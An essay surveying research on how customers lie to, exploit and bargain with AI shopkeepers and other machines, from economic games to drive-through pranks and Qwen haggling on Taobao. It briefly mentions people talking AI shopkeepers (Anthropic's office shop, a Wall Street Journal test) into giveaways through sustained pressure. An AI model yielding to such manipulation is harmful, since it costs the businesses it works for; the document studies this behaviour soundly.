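Shoplifting has grown as self-checkouts have spread, and exploratory research at the University of Leicester suggested in 2016 that a lower risk of getting caught might be one reason. Because these losses involve real goods and real customers, they are better evidence that people take advantage of machines than experiments with imagined bills. It is harder to tell why people do it, because removing a cashier removes both a witness and someone whose opinion matters to the customer. Honest customers also make scanning mistakes that look like theft in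 a shop's accounts.

### When the machine can check

Nobody could catch a liar in the coin-tossing task, but a shop often can, for instance by looking up an order number. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) paid people according to a number they drew in private and then reported. A human or a machine might check the report, and anyone caught lying paid a substantial penalty. Some participants knew how the checking worked, and others had only a vague idea.

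People exaggerated more to a machine than to a human when the rules were vague, but about as much to either when the rules were clear. Under vague rules, fewer people told the machine small lies, and more either told the truth or claimed the highest amount possible.

Protte and Mir Djawadi used real money and a real penalty, and they varied who did the checking rather than who served the customer. These differences may explain why their result seems to conflict with the laptop experiments, where the prospect of an audit did not narrow the gap. Their result is more useful to a shop that can verify claims. It suggests that explaining how the system checks a claim may work better than leaving customers to guess, at least if the checks are good. An AI shopkeeper that decides requests for reasons the customer can't see is closer to the vague version.

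Monitoring by software doesn't always keep people honest. Uber's app tracks drivers more closely than a taxi firm does, yet a comparison cited by Protte and Mir Djawadi found that detours at passengers' expense were more common in Uber rides than in conventional taxi rides when surge pricing was in force. The comparison looked at real behaviour, but the two groups work under different pay and rules, and it covered drivers rather than customers.

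### Cues that make people more honest

Making a machine seem more human helped in several experiments. Kim and colleagues found that humanlike features reduced unethical behaviour, and the servant AI in Lei and colleagues' experiments had a weaker effect when it looked human. People who think of AI as humanlike are also somewhat more willing to report being undercharged. It is unclear how human a machine must seem to make customers more honest. The recorded voices in Zurich made almost no difference.

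Signs that a machine is aware of what is happening may affect people's honesty more than its looks or voice. Protte and Mir Djawadi report that people cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar that signalled awareness than when they were alone, even if it could not intervene. Being alone is a low standard, though, and a clerk might have reduced cheating further. In a later experiment with text chat, signs of agency, the capacity to act and decide for oneself, made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot.

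In that experiment, people were also as honest with an ordinary online form as with a human in a chat, whereas in Zurich they had cheated more with the form. Its results also conflict with those of the checkout experiment, where the more humanlike machine did better than the plain one. Perhaps a form reminds people of official paperwork in some settings and makes them feel unobserved in others, but nobody has tested this.

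The evidence on eye contact is also mixed. Maréchal and colleagues note that several studies found people more honest or generous when they saw a picture of watching eyes, but that others failed to replicate the result. There is little reason to expect that making an AI look more competent would help much, because Kim and colleagues found that perceived competence did not explain why people behave worse towards machines. Looking competent might still help if customers took it as a sign that the system would catch them being dishonest.

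*Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which polite service robots made some customers more willing to behave unethically. These were customers who think of themselves mainly as independent individuals. Deference may make a robot seem more like a servant, which would fit the findings of Lei and colleagues. Customers might be more honest with an AI shopkeeper presented as a business partner than with one that promises to serve their every wish.

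How the shop treats customers also matters. Sun and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a restaurant's AI had discriminated against them. Afterwards, participants expected to feel less guilty about staying silent when a bill that should have been 260 came to only 220, and they were more willing to stay silent. An AI shopkeeper that charges customers different prices for no apparent reason could provoke the same response. The researchers also cite an experiment in which the usual gap reversed, with customers more likely to behave unethically towards staff who had excluded them from service than towards a robot that had done the same.

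The findings of Li and colleagues imply that a shop could make customers more honest by hiding from them that they are talking to an AI, but this would be deceptive. A more defensible option is to keep a person involved, as Andon Market does with its clerks. Espartel and colleagues recommend human oversight for similar reasons, though they did not test it.

### From lying to haggling

These experiments measured whether people lied or kept quiet about errors, but many customers of AI shopkeepers simply ask for a lower price, and they risk only lost time and perhaps some embarrassment.

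The dispute over causes matters for haggling. If people are less honest with machines mainly because they expect to feel less guilt, customers should lie more to AI shopkeepers but not make many more honest requests. If the main reason is that they worry less about what the seller thinks of them, they should do more of both. In Study 3, people felt about half as judged by the chatbot as by Alex, which gives some support to the second explanation. But even with Alex the average rating was below the middle of the scale, so chatting with a human may not be very embarrassing, and an AI might make more difference when it replaces a person at a counter.

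Someone willing to keep a mistaken discount may not be willing to invent a story to get one. The laptop customer only had to say nothing, and Sun and colleagues point out that people consider it less wrong to profit passively from a seller's error than to actively seek an undeserved benefit. Forging board minutes, as one Wall Street Journal reporter did, goes much further than leaving a chatbot's mistake uncorrected.

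People's willingness to lie to a machine also depends on the purpose of the lie. In experiments, people were more willing to lie to an AI than to a human for material gain, but less willing to lie to it to look good. If customers don't feel judged by a machine, they have no reason to impress it. They might therefore make more false claims about a rival's prices to an AI shopkeeper than to a clerk, but boast less.

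The American Marketing Association's *Bad News Send an AI Good News Send a Human* (2022) describes research in which customers received an offer much worse than they expected, such as a return trip at three times the price of the outward one. They were more likely to accept it from an AI than from a human, because they did not think the AI was being selfish. Customers responded better to an unexpectedly good offer when it came from a human. Customers who don't suspect a machine of greed may therefore feel less need to haggle with it over a high price, even though doing so would embarrass them less than haggling with a person.

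## How people bargain and cooperate with machines in experiments

In experimental games played for money, people share less with machines than with other people, and many take advantage of a machine that cooperates with them. When bargaining over price, people tend to open with a lower offer to a machine than to a person, but in several experiments they accepted a machine's offers as readily as a person's, or more so.

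Most of these experiments are economic games, in which players' choices determine their cash payouts under fixed rules. A game leaves out nearly everything that happens in a shop, but it lets researchers swap a human partner for a machine and keep the rest the same. They usually find that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap they call the machine penalty.

The penalty applies to only some kinds of behaviour. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined 146 studies in which human and machine partners performed equally well. People were clearly less generous and helpful towards machines, by 0.65 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. Their strategic choices in economic games differed by only 0.09 standard deviations and their willingness to rely on the partner by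 0.02, neither statistically significant. People seem to care less about a machine's interests but pursue their own in much the same way. The result for generosity rests on only nine studies, and the search for studies ended in February 2024, so few of the studies can have used recent language models.

### Exploiting a partner that trusts first

In the trust game, the first player can either stop at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either cooperates, which gives each player 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. A shop runs a similar risk when it refunds a customer before the goods come back, because the customer can keep both the goods and the money.

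If r is the chance that the second player cooperates, a first player who trusts can expect 70r points. Trusting therefore pays better than stopping when

70r > 30, or r > 43%

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Each person played once and knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. Some played the trust game, and others played the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each is tempted to defect, although both do better if both cooperate. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

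| Share of people who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| United States, trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| United States, prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, trust game, first player | 68% | 79% |
| Japan, trust game, second player | 66% | 56% |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% |

Americans who moved first trusted the AI about as much as they trusted a person. But among those who moved second, after their partner had cooperated, about two-thirds of those playing with an AI took the 100 points, compared with a quarter of those playing with a person. Because their partner had already cooperated, they had no need to protect themselves. Karpus and colleagues use the term "algorithm exploitation" for taking advantage of a machine one expects to cooperate, when one wouldn't take advantage of a person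 expected to do the same.

With American second players, an AI that trusted its partner would have earned about 24 points on average (0.34 × 70), less than the 30 it would have earned by stopping. A trusting human would have earned about 53. In Japan, a trusting AI would have earned about 39, still more than by stopping.

The evidence from Karpus and colleagues doesn't quite establish their claim that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. Japanese second players cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with humans. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers calculate that their experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. They have better evidence that exploitation in the trust game was weaker in Japan than in the United States, but they couldn't show a difference between the two countries in the prisoner's dilemma.

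Guilt may explain why Japan was different. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited their partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. Other research suggests that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel pleasure or pain. Japanese participants may also worry more about their reputation, even with a machine, or be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the machine's earnings.

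These explanations remain speculative. The researchers asked about guilt after people had made their choices, and the averages cover only those who exploited their partner, so they leave out anyone whom guilt had stopped. The experiments also took place in 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a language model.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

Nobody received the points that the AI earned in these games, but an AI shopkeeper's earnings go to its owner. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) tested 1,198 people in the United States to see how much this matters. Each participant chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for the participant. In some games the partner had no say, and in others the partner could first decide whether to let the participant choose.

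Participants shared 29.9% of the time when their partner was human. When their partner was a machine, they shared 24.3% of the time if another participant would receive its earnings and 23.5% if its programmer would. They shared 13.4% of the time if the machine kept the money and 9.4% if nobody received it. Knowing that another participant would get the money closed about two-thirds of the gap between a human partner and a machine that kept its earnings.

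When participants were not told who would get the machine's earnings, they shared 14.5% of the time, about as often as when the machine kept them. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people fill in the missing information in whatever way suits them. They also checked the instructions of 160 earlier experiments, and 132 did not say what happened to the machine's earnings. Much of the evidence for a machine penalty therefore comes from experiments in which participants could assume that taking the money hurt no one.

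The penalty could therefore be smaller in a shop whose owner the customers know. Most customers realise that a shop's takings go to somebody, but they may see a large company as closer to "nobody" than to a fellow participant. The experiment didn't include a large company. The employees who talked Anthropic's shopkeeper into giving goods away are very unlikely to have thought they were taking from a struggling owner.

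A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether having a person behind the machine helps in bargaining. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third, and the points lost value every second until they did. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI, but all of them were human, so any difference in how people treated the "AI" players came from the label and not from how a machine behaves.

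In groups that included both players marked as human and players marked as AI, those marked as AI earned about 18% less, an average of £0.73 a round against £0.88. Other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the agreements they joined. The difference began with the opening offers, when players marked as human who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap in earnings didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds.

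Some participants read that the AI players acted independently, while others read that the AI players might be deciding on behalf of a person. The gap was £0.160 for the first group and £0.148 for the second, so mentioning a person made no clear difference, although the data don't rule out a modest one. This may not conflict with von Schenk and colleagues' results as much as it seems to. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants who would receive the money, while Godazgar and colleagues left participants to infer it. Participants in the Godazgar study were also competing for a share, and people trying to win a negotiation may give little thought to who loses.

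### Selfish, fair and unfailingly cooperative machines

The AI in the trust game behaved like an average person. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instead instructed language models to be cooperative, selfish or fair. In the experiment, 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each round with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. Some had human partners, and the others played with the models. The fair model weighed its own interest against the common interest and slightly favoured its own.

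People who knew their partner was a machine cooperated with the fair model about as often as people cooperated with one another. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative model, even though it cooperated almost every time, and least with the selfish one.

People treated even the fair model slightly differently from a human. They agreed to cooperate with it more often than with other people but also broke those agreements more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. A shop that counted only friendly conversations would miss the higher rate of broken agreements.

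It isn't clear why the fair model did better than the cooperative one. Wang and colleagues paid participants for correctly guessing how often others in the same situation had cooperated, and this guess predicted a person's own cooperation better than anything else the researchers measured. People who played with the fair model expected others to cooperate with it. Among those who played with the cooperative model, some expected others to return its generosity and some expected them to exploit it. A partner that always gives way may leave people unsure whether it is normal to take advantage of it. But participants guessed after playing, so their own choices could have shaped their guesses.

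The researchers repeated the experiment without telling participants whether their partners were human, and the main results were the same. This suggests that people treat a pushover worse than a fair partner even when they don't know the partner is a machine. Some participants may have guessed, though, since the models' messages were unusually clear and polite.

Across the three kinds of model, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke a promise to cooperate. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data, and its coefficients put the peak at about 18% of promises broken. This finding could mislead a shop owner, because it is a correlation that comes largely from comparing three different characters. The cooperative model kept all its promises, the fair one broke a few and the selfish one broke many, but they also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated.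 The researchers didn't test a single model while varying only how often it broke its promises.

The result therefore doesn't justify deceiving customers. A stranger loses only a few points when a promise is broken in the game, but a broken promise in a shop harms a customer who relied on it. A seller can also protect its own interests without making the promise, for example by politely declining a discount. That may achieve what the fair model did, but the experiment didn't test it.

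### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

Haggling differs from these games because both sides have to agree before either gains anything. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points, each worth 40 yen. The Osaka discussion paper of April 2026 and the August preprint with the same title are the same work, so they count as one piece of evidence.

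The first player proposes a division, which the second player can accept or refuse with a counteroffer. The first player can then accept the counteroffer or refuse it and make a final offer. Each refusal cuts the value of the first player's points to 60% of its previous level and the second player's to 40%.

If both players cared only about money, the first player would offer very little, which can be worked out from the last stage backwards:

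- At the final stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays.
- At the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which are also worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The remaining 40 points would be worth 16 to the second player.
- At the first stage, the second player should accept anything above 16.

Almost nobody opened that low. Participants played ten rounds in one of three conditions, with 26 people in each. In one condition, they bargained with each other. In another, they bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and knew that nobody would be paid for its points. In the last, a participant's payment could depend on what GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against someone else, so the model's earnings might go to a person.

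| | Human opponent | AI | AI whose earnings might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by participants | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that participants accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| First player's share of the final payout | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

Participants offered the AI less than they offered one another, and far fewer proposed an equal split with the AI. Their offers weren't clearly higher when a person might receive the AI's earnings. Godazgar and colleagues similarly found that describing an AI as a person's representative made little difference to how it fared.

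The lower offers are a little surprising because this experiment took place in Japan, where Karpus and colleagues had found no clear exploitation. People who are unwilling to exploit a cooperative machine may still be willing to bargain hard with it. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two experiments were five years apart and differed in their participants and the kind of AI.

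When the AI made the opening offer, it proposed giving the participant exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. Participants could not gain by refusing 40, because even if the AI later conceded all 100 points, they would be worth only 40 to the participant by then. Yet in the condition where nobody received the AI's earnings, participants refused about one in seven of its low offers, roughly as often as they refused low offers from people. Evidently, some people will give up money to reject an unequal split even when a machine proposes it.

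Participants became more tolerant of the machine with experience, and in the last five rounds they accepted its low offers more readily than low offers from people. Afterwards, those who had bargained with the AI reported less anger and disappointment. But each condition had so few people, and the difference in acceptance appeared in only half the rounds, that the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

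Acceptance changed most when the AI's earnings might go to a person. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants avoided refusing because a refusal might now cost another human money. Some participants may instead have accepted low offers in the hope of being paid the AI's larger share, since they were told only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings. Fu and colleagues report that most participants understood the rule, which makes this less likely.

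The AI was hard to classify as tough or soft. It refused about 18% of participants' offers below 50 points. It then made counteroffers that gave the participant an average of 58 or 59 points. In 40 of 41 cases, the counteroffer left the AI with less than the offer it had just refused. A customer facing such a seller would benefit from accepting its refusal calmly and waiting for the next offer.

### Prices and offers from machines

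Studies of customers resemble retail more closely, though most use imagined purchases. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations between businesses and consumers, between businesses, and between consumers. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer than when a person did. They believed the algorithm calculated precisely and knew the market well, so they apparently saw less reason to challenge its price.

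The belief had the strongest effect on people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, and suggesting that AI can be wrong weakened it. If real customers behave the same way, an AI seller with an undeserved reputation for accuracy would gain the most from poorer customers.

*Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) looks at motives instead of accuracy. It is the source of the earlier finding that customers accept an unexpectedly bad offer more readily from an AI because they don't suspect it of greed. The effect depends on how human the AI seems. Customers attribute stronger intentions to a more humanlike AI and give it more credit for a good offer. The researchers call the readiness to accept bad offers from machines a "blind spot" and question whether businesses should exploit it.

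A field experiment with real transactions supports part of this. In *Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke and colleagues studied an American clothing retailer that buys back used clothes. Customers described their clothes to a chatbot, received a cash offer and, if they accepted, printed a shipping label. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot humanlike features: humour, pauses before replying and signs of social presence.

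In one experiment, a more humanlike chatbot closed more deals, perhaps partly because customers were more willing to give it the personal information a sale required. But customers also became more sensitive to the size of the offer. Schanke and colleagues suggest that a humanlike chatbot leads people to consider whether an offer is fair, or to treat the exchange as a negotiation. The customers were selling, not buying, and the experiment predates today's language models, but it shows how the same design could help a shop complete sales while making customers more critical of its prices.

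Other experiments give mixed results on whether people accept more from machines than from humans. Several used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes a 2003 experiment in which people rejected unfair offers from a human more often than those from a computer, though they rejected many of the computer's as well. In a 2025 experiment included in Fu and colleagues' literature review, people instead rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. In another experiment in that review, many people preferred a human opponent even when choosing one cost them money.

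How people communicate with the machine may also matter. The same review describes an experiment in which people acting as retailers bought goods from language models acting as suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of negotiations between humans. The models obtained higher wholesale prices only when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange nothing but formal offers. This is only one experiment, but it raises the possibility that being able to argue in words helps the person more than the machine.

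People may find bargaining with a machine less unpleasant than bargaining with a person. Zhou and colleagues found that when the two sides had opposing goals, people were more satisfied after dealing with a machine than with a human. They found no clear difference in cooperative encounters.

### Can one explanation fit both?

How people expect a machine to respond to pressure could explain the results on both cooperation and prices. People may take advantage of a machine they expect to give way, and accept the terms of one they think is firm and exact. If so, customers will make more demands of a shopkeeper that hands out discount codes than of an algorithm that seems to have calculated the right price.

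Machines vary a great deal in how firmly they bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), humans, language models and programs that calculated their moves from probabilities played the same bargaining game. The language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while the calculating programs pushed for the largest gain and often refused offers. Results for "machines" in general may therefore group together bargaining partners that people have good reason to treat differently.

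| What the machine did | Study | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted its partner first | Karpus and colleagues | Americans exploited it far more often than a human, and Japanese participants did not clearly do so |
| Almost always cooperated | Wang and colleagues | Cooperated less than with humans |
| Cooperated but slightly favoured itself | Wang and colleagues | Cooperated about as much as with humans |
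| Looked after only itself | Wang and colleagues | Cooperated least |
| Offered 40 points out of 100 nearly every time | Fu and colleagues | Accepted about as often as low offers from humans |
| Made offers that seemed precise and well informed | Shen and Jin | Adjusted their counteroffers less |

Most of the results in the table fit the pattern, but the selfish model's results show that a machine doesn't get good treatment just by refusing to give way. Cooperating with a partner that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma only loses money, whereas accepting a firm offer in a negotiation can be the best choice available, so firmness helps a seller only if the customer still gains from the deal.

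The explanation also may not be specific to machines. In the earlier model of asking, any seller who gives way easily, human or machine, encourages requests. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they didn't tell participants what their partners were. The explanation would be specific to machines only if people respond more strongly to weakness or firmness in a machine than in a person.

A rival explanation needs no beliefs about firmness at all. It holds that people simply have weaker social feelings towards machines, both kind and hostile. Suppose that a person values each point the partner receives at a points of their own. A second player in the trust game then cooperates if

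70 + 70a > 100, or a > 0.43

Someone who cares enough about a human to pass this threshold may not care enough about a machine.

The same person may also resent getting the smaller share. Suppose that each point by which the other side gets more feels like a loss of b points. In the ultimatum game, an offer of x points out of 100, where x is less than 50, is then worth accepting if

x > b × (100 − 2x)

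An offer of 20 leaves the other side 60 points ahead. With a human, b might be 0.5, so the resentment equals 30 points, more than the 20 offered, and the person refuses. With a machine, b might be 0.2, so the resentment equals only 12 points and the person accepts. These values are invented, but they show how weaker feelings could make the same person more willing both to exploit a machine and to accept a poor offer from it.

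This explanation fits the low offers to AI players, the weaker guilt Americans felt after exploiting one, and Garvey and colleagues' finding about greed. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people are less generous to machines but otherwise play economic games with them much as they do with humans. It fits less well with the results from Osaka, where participants overall refused low offers from a machine about as often as from a person. It also doesn't explain Shen and Jin's finding that belief in an algorithm's accuracy matters.

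Giving in to a firm machine and feeling less resentment towards it don't explain why people sometimes reject an AI's unfavourable offers more often than a human's. Some may dislike having a machine decide what they get. Several causes may be at work, with their balance depending on the person and the stakes.

### What would refute it

The most direct test would vary the seller's firmness separately from whether customers think it is a human or a machine. Customers would bargain over the same product with a seller that either gives a small discount at the first request or politely refuses. In each group, half would believe the seller was human and half would believe it was a machine. The researchers would count how many customers asked again. If the first explanation is right, believing the seller is a machine should make customers more likely to ask again when it gives a discount, but no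 more likely, and perhaps less, when it refuses.

The explanation predicts that a larger share of customers will ask again when a yielding seller is a machine than when it is a person, and that the share will be no larger for a firm machine than for a firm person. If the share were clearly larger for machines in both cases, by about the same amount, people would simply be pushing machines harder, whether or not the seller was firm. If the share were the same for machines and people in both cases, customers would be responding to how the seller behaves and not to what it is. Either result would refute the explanation as an account of how people treat machines.

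No experiment described here has this design. Godazgar and colleagues varied the label but not the partner's firmness. Wang and colleagues varied the machine's character but didn't control how the human partners behaved, so they had no always-cooperative human to compare with the cooperative model.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) describe the existing evidence on negotiations between humans and AI as mixed. They suggest giving AI negotiators set levels of warmth and dominance, which human negotiators find hard to maintain when provoked. A researcher could use this method to present the same system, at the same level of dominance, as a human seller to some participants and as an AI seller to others. That would mean deceiving some participants about whether the seller was human, so it should be done in a laboratory, where researchers can explain the deception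 afterwards, and not in a shop.

A second experiment could test whether customers give in to a machine because it is firm or because it seems accurate. One machine would refuse to lower a price it had visibly calculated from market data, and another would refuse just as firmly to lower a price it had visibly drawn at random. If customers accepted both prices equally often, belief in the machine's accuracy would not explain why they give in. If they accepted only the calculated price, firmness alone would not be enough, and a shop couldn't expect customers to stop haggling just because its AI refuses to lower prices.

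## Repeated attempts, shared tricks and AI buyers

A customer refused by a machine can usually ask again within seconds without annoying anyone. Even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts, especially when customers copy each other's tricks or have their own AI ask for them.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

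1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.30 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, or about 83%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 83% | over 99% |

Even if a system turns down 95% of requests, on these assumptions nearly two-thirds of customers who ask it 20 times get what they want. A shop that tests its system with only one request per test customer would miss this.

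If nothing changes between attempts, a customer who had good reason to try once should keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected gain is g − c/p, where g is the value of the discount and c is the cost of each attempt. For a $10 discount with p = 0.30 and c = $0.20, the expected gain is about $9.33, compared with $2.80 from asking only once.

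### Why real attempts are not independent

A customer can usually learn something about the seller from a refusal. If 30% of shops always gave a discount and the rest never did, a first request would succeed 30% of the time, but asking the same shop four more times would not raise the customer's chance of getting one.

Most sellers are somewhere in between. Suppose that half of AI shopkeepers never give a discount and the other half agree to 60% of requests. The first request again has a 30% chance. After one refusal, the customer should suspect a strict seller, and the chance that the next request succeeds is

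0.6 × (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.17

By the same reasoning, the chance that the next request succeeds drops to 0.08 after two refusals, 0.04 after three and 0.015 after four. With $10 at stake, a customer whose requests cost $2 each should stop after the first refusal, because the second request is worth $1.71. A customer whose requests cost $0.20 each should ask up to four times, which raises the overall chance of a discount from 30% to 49%. Cheaper requests therefore help customers even when each refusal makes the next success less likely, but by much less than the simple formula suggests.

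Customers also learn from refusals and change their story, which can make a later attempt more likely to succeed than the first. Pressure can build up within one long conversation, as it did over the 140 messages that led to the giveaway at the Wall Street Journal. If the system keeps no record of the old chat, opening a new one erases the earlier refusals, which makes the attempts more independent and brings the customer closer to the 83%.

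If a system remembers its refusals and sticks to them unless the customer offers new information, the chance of success over five identical requests falls back to about 30%. Customers who notice this have little reason to repeat themselves. A clerk does much the same by recognising a face, but software has to recognise an account, and a customer may be able to open another one. Memory can also hurt a shop if customers can use it to cite past concessions, as those in Anthropic's office did with other people's discount codes.

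### How a working trick spreads

The same formula applies to a crowd of customers. If each has a 1% chance of finding a trick, the chance that at least one of 300 customers finds it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The others can then copy it without the trial and error.

A story that fools one human clerk may not fool the next, but when a chain uses the same AI in hundreds of branches, a trick that works in one will probably work in all of them. However, the chain can also read about the trick online and fix every branch with one update, which is much faster than retraining hundreds of people.

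Some tricks spread as advice. *Man Goes To Wendy's. Then He Orders 10,000 Cups Of Water* (Bjella, 2026) described a customer who ordered the water from a drive-through AI so that it would pass him to an employee, and told readers how to do the same. If a shop passes every strange request to its staff, customers may learn to make strange requests to reach a person.

### Pranks and novelty

In August 2025, *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (Stone, 2025) reported that the chain's AI, then in more than 500 locations, had processed prank orders such as one for 18,000 cups of water, and that clips of its failures had become a steady source of comedy. People also ordered food from other restaurants' menus, according to McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025).

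These customers had no use for 18,000 cups of water, so they ordered them for the fun of seeing what would happen, and perhaps for an audience online. Pranking a cashier is less rewarding, because the cashier will almost certainly say no and may be upset. A prankster doesn't know how an AI will respond, and a strange refusal can be as funny as a strange acceptance. Making the system stricter may therefore deter bargain hunters more than pranksters.

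The pranks still affected people. NDTV's *Taco Bell Slows Down AI Rollout After '18,000 Water Cups' Prank* reports that the water order crashed the system at one restaurant. According to McGraw Hill's account, employees were monitoring nearly every order, and some customers who raised their voices at the AI were surprised when a worker broke in and said they had been listening all along.

The novelty seems to wear off. Anthropic's employees tired of pressing their office shop for deals, although some moved on to more elaborate tricks. For drive-throughs, the evidence is indirect. Taco Bell slowed its rollout in 2025, but by October 2026 it had AI at more than 890 drive-throughs, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the chain's AI takes 1.1 million orders a month,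 and that the orders needing an employee's help have fallen by half since January. Better software could explain that fall even if customers behave as they did before. But at that volume, even a thousand joke orders a month would be less than 0.1% of the total.

Each customer may lose interest after a few attempts, but a new shop or a new kind of AI brings in people who haven't tried it yet. A chain should probably expect a burst of testing by customers whenever it introduces a system somewhere new.

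### Customers who send an AI to bargain

In November 2026, Chinese shoppers began sharing stories of bargaining through Qwen, Alibaba's AI assistant. A shopper gives Qwen a target price and a link to a product on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace. Qwen then messages the seller's customer service to ask for a lower price. If the seller refuses, Qwen may ask for a coupon, a member's price or a gift instead, as *千问下场帮你砍一刀，AI开始替i人“丢脸”了*, from the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), explains.

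The best-known successes appear in the Jimu News (极目新闻) report *网友用AI砍价，小件砍30元、大件砍200元，有店铺“崩溃”了* (2026). One shopper got a handmade iron pan priced at 210 yuan for 180. Another let Qwen search a shopping cart for items that might be negotiable. It chose a floor cleaner priced at 2,099 yuan and got it for 1,899, with a gift worth 199 yuan. A third saved 40 yuan on a coat during a lunch break.

The price cuts of 14% on the pan and 10% on the floor cleaner were close to the 10% that human testers typically got in Vienna just by asking, so they don't suggest that Qwen is an unusually good negotiator. They also come from shoppers who chose to post their results, and people are less likely to post about failed attempts.

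Qwen's main effect may be to make asking for a discount easier. Many shoppers already knew they could ask customer service for one but found it tedious, embarrassing or not worth the trouble, according to *“千问砍价”火了，有商家直呼“吃不消”* (每日经济新闻 [National Business Daily], 2026). Delegating the haggling removes most of the effort but not necessarily all of the embarrassment. *“商家求顾客不要用AI砍价”上热搜，年轻人玩疯的千问砍价真让他们用爽了吗* (孙, 2026) reports that the buyer of the pan cringed throughout while watching Qwen sweet-talk the seller for nearly half an hour. The same article describes shoppers sharing ready-made haggling instructions under the name of a secret martial-arts manual, so tricks also spread among people who use AI buyers.

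A reporter's test supports the idea that Qwen mostly just does the asking. For *“AI砍价”火了！有人砍价成功薅到赠品 也有商家叫苦不迭* (陈, 2026), an article for the news site Zhejiang Online, Chen Zhuoyu told Qwen to get the biggest discount it could on a robot vacuum priced at 3,099 yuan, hoping to pay no more than 2,500. After about 25 minutes, the brand's official store had not lowered the price, but it had offered a 20-yuan voucher, entry into a prize draw for cleaning fluid, a two-year guarantee and a refund of the difference if the price fell within 30 days. The next day Chen asked the same store in person, as an ordinary customer, and got the same offer.

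The store didn't mention these benefits until someone asked, so Qwen still helped a shopper who wouldn't have asked. It helped another shopper most by comparing prices. It found an e-reader for 1,359 yuan that cost 1,700 in the brand's own store. Its haggling got only another 9 yuan off and a screen protector.

Chen also tested haggling on an air fryer, a child's car seat and other goods. Official brand stores mostly replied with standard phrases and offered small extras, while small independent shops were more willing to lower their prices. Shelegia and Sherman had found a similar gap between large and small firms in a study of human customers in Vienna.

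Persistence did not help much against a firm seller. TMTPost describes another reporter's attempt to use Qwen to get strawberries for 40 yuan instead of 50. After the seller refused, Qwen asked twice more, for a coupon or a special price link, and gave up after about ten minutes. When the reporter tried to bargain over a piece of clothing, Taobao blocked Qwen for visiting too often.

### Delegation and dishonesty

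Using an AI buyer could also make customers less honest, because they wouldn't have to lie themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a one as a six earned them five extra cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

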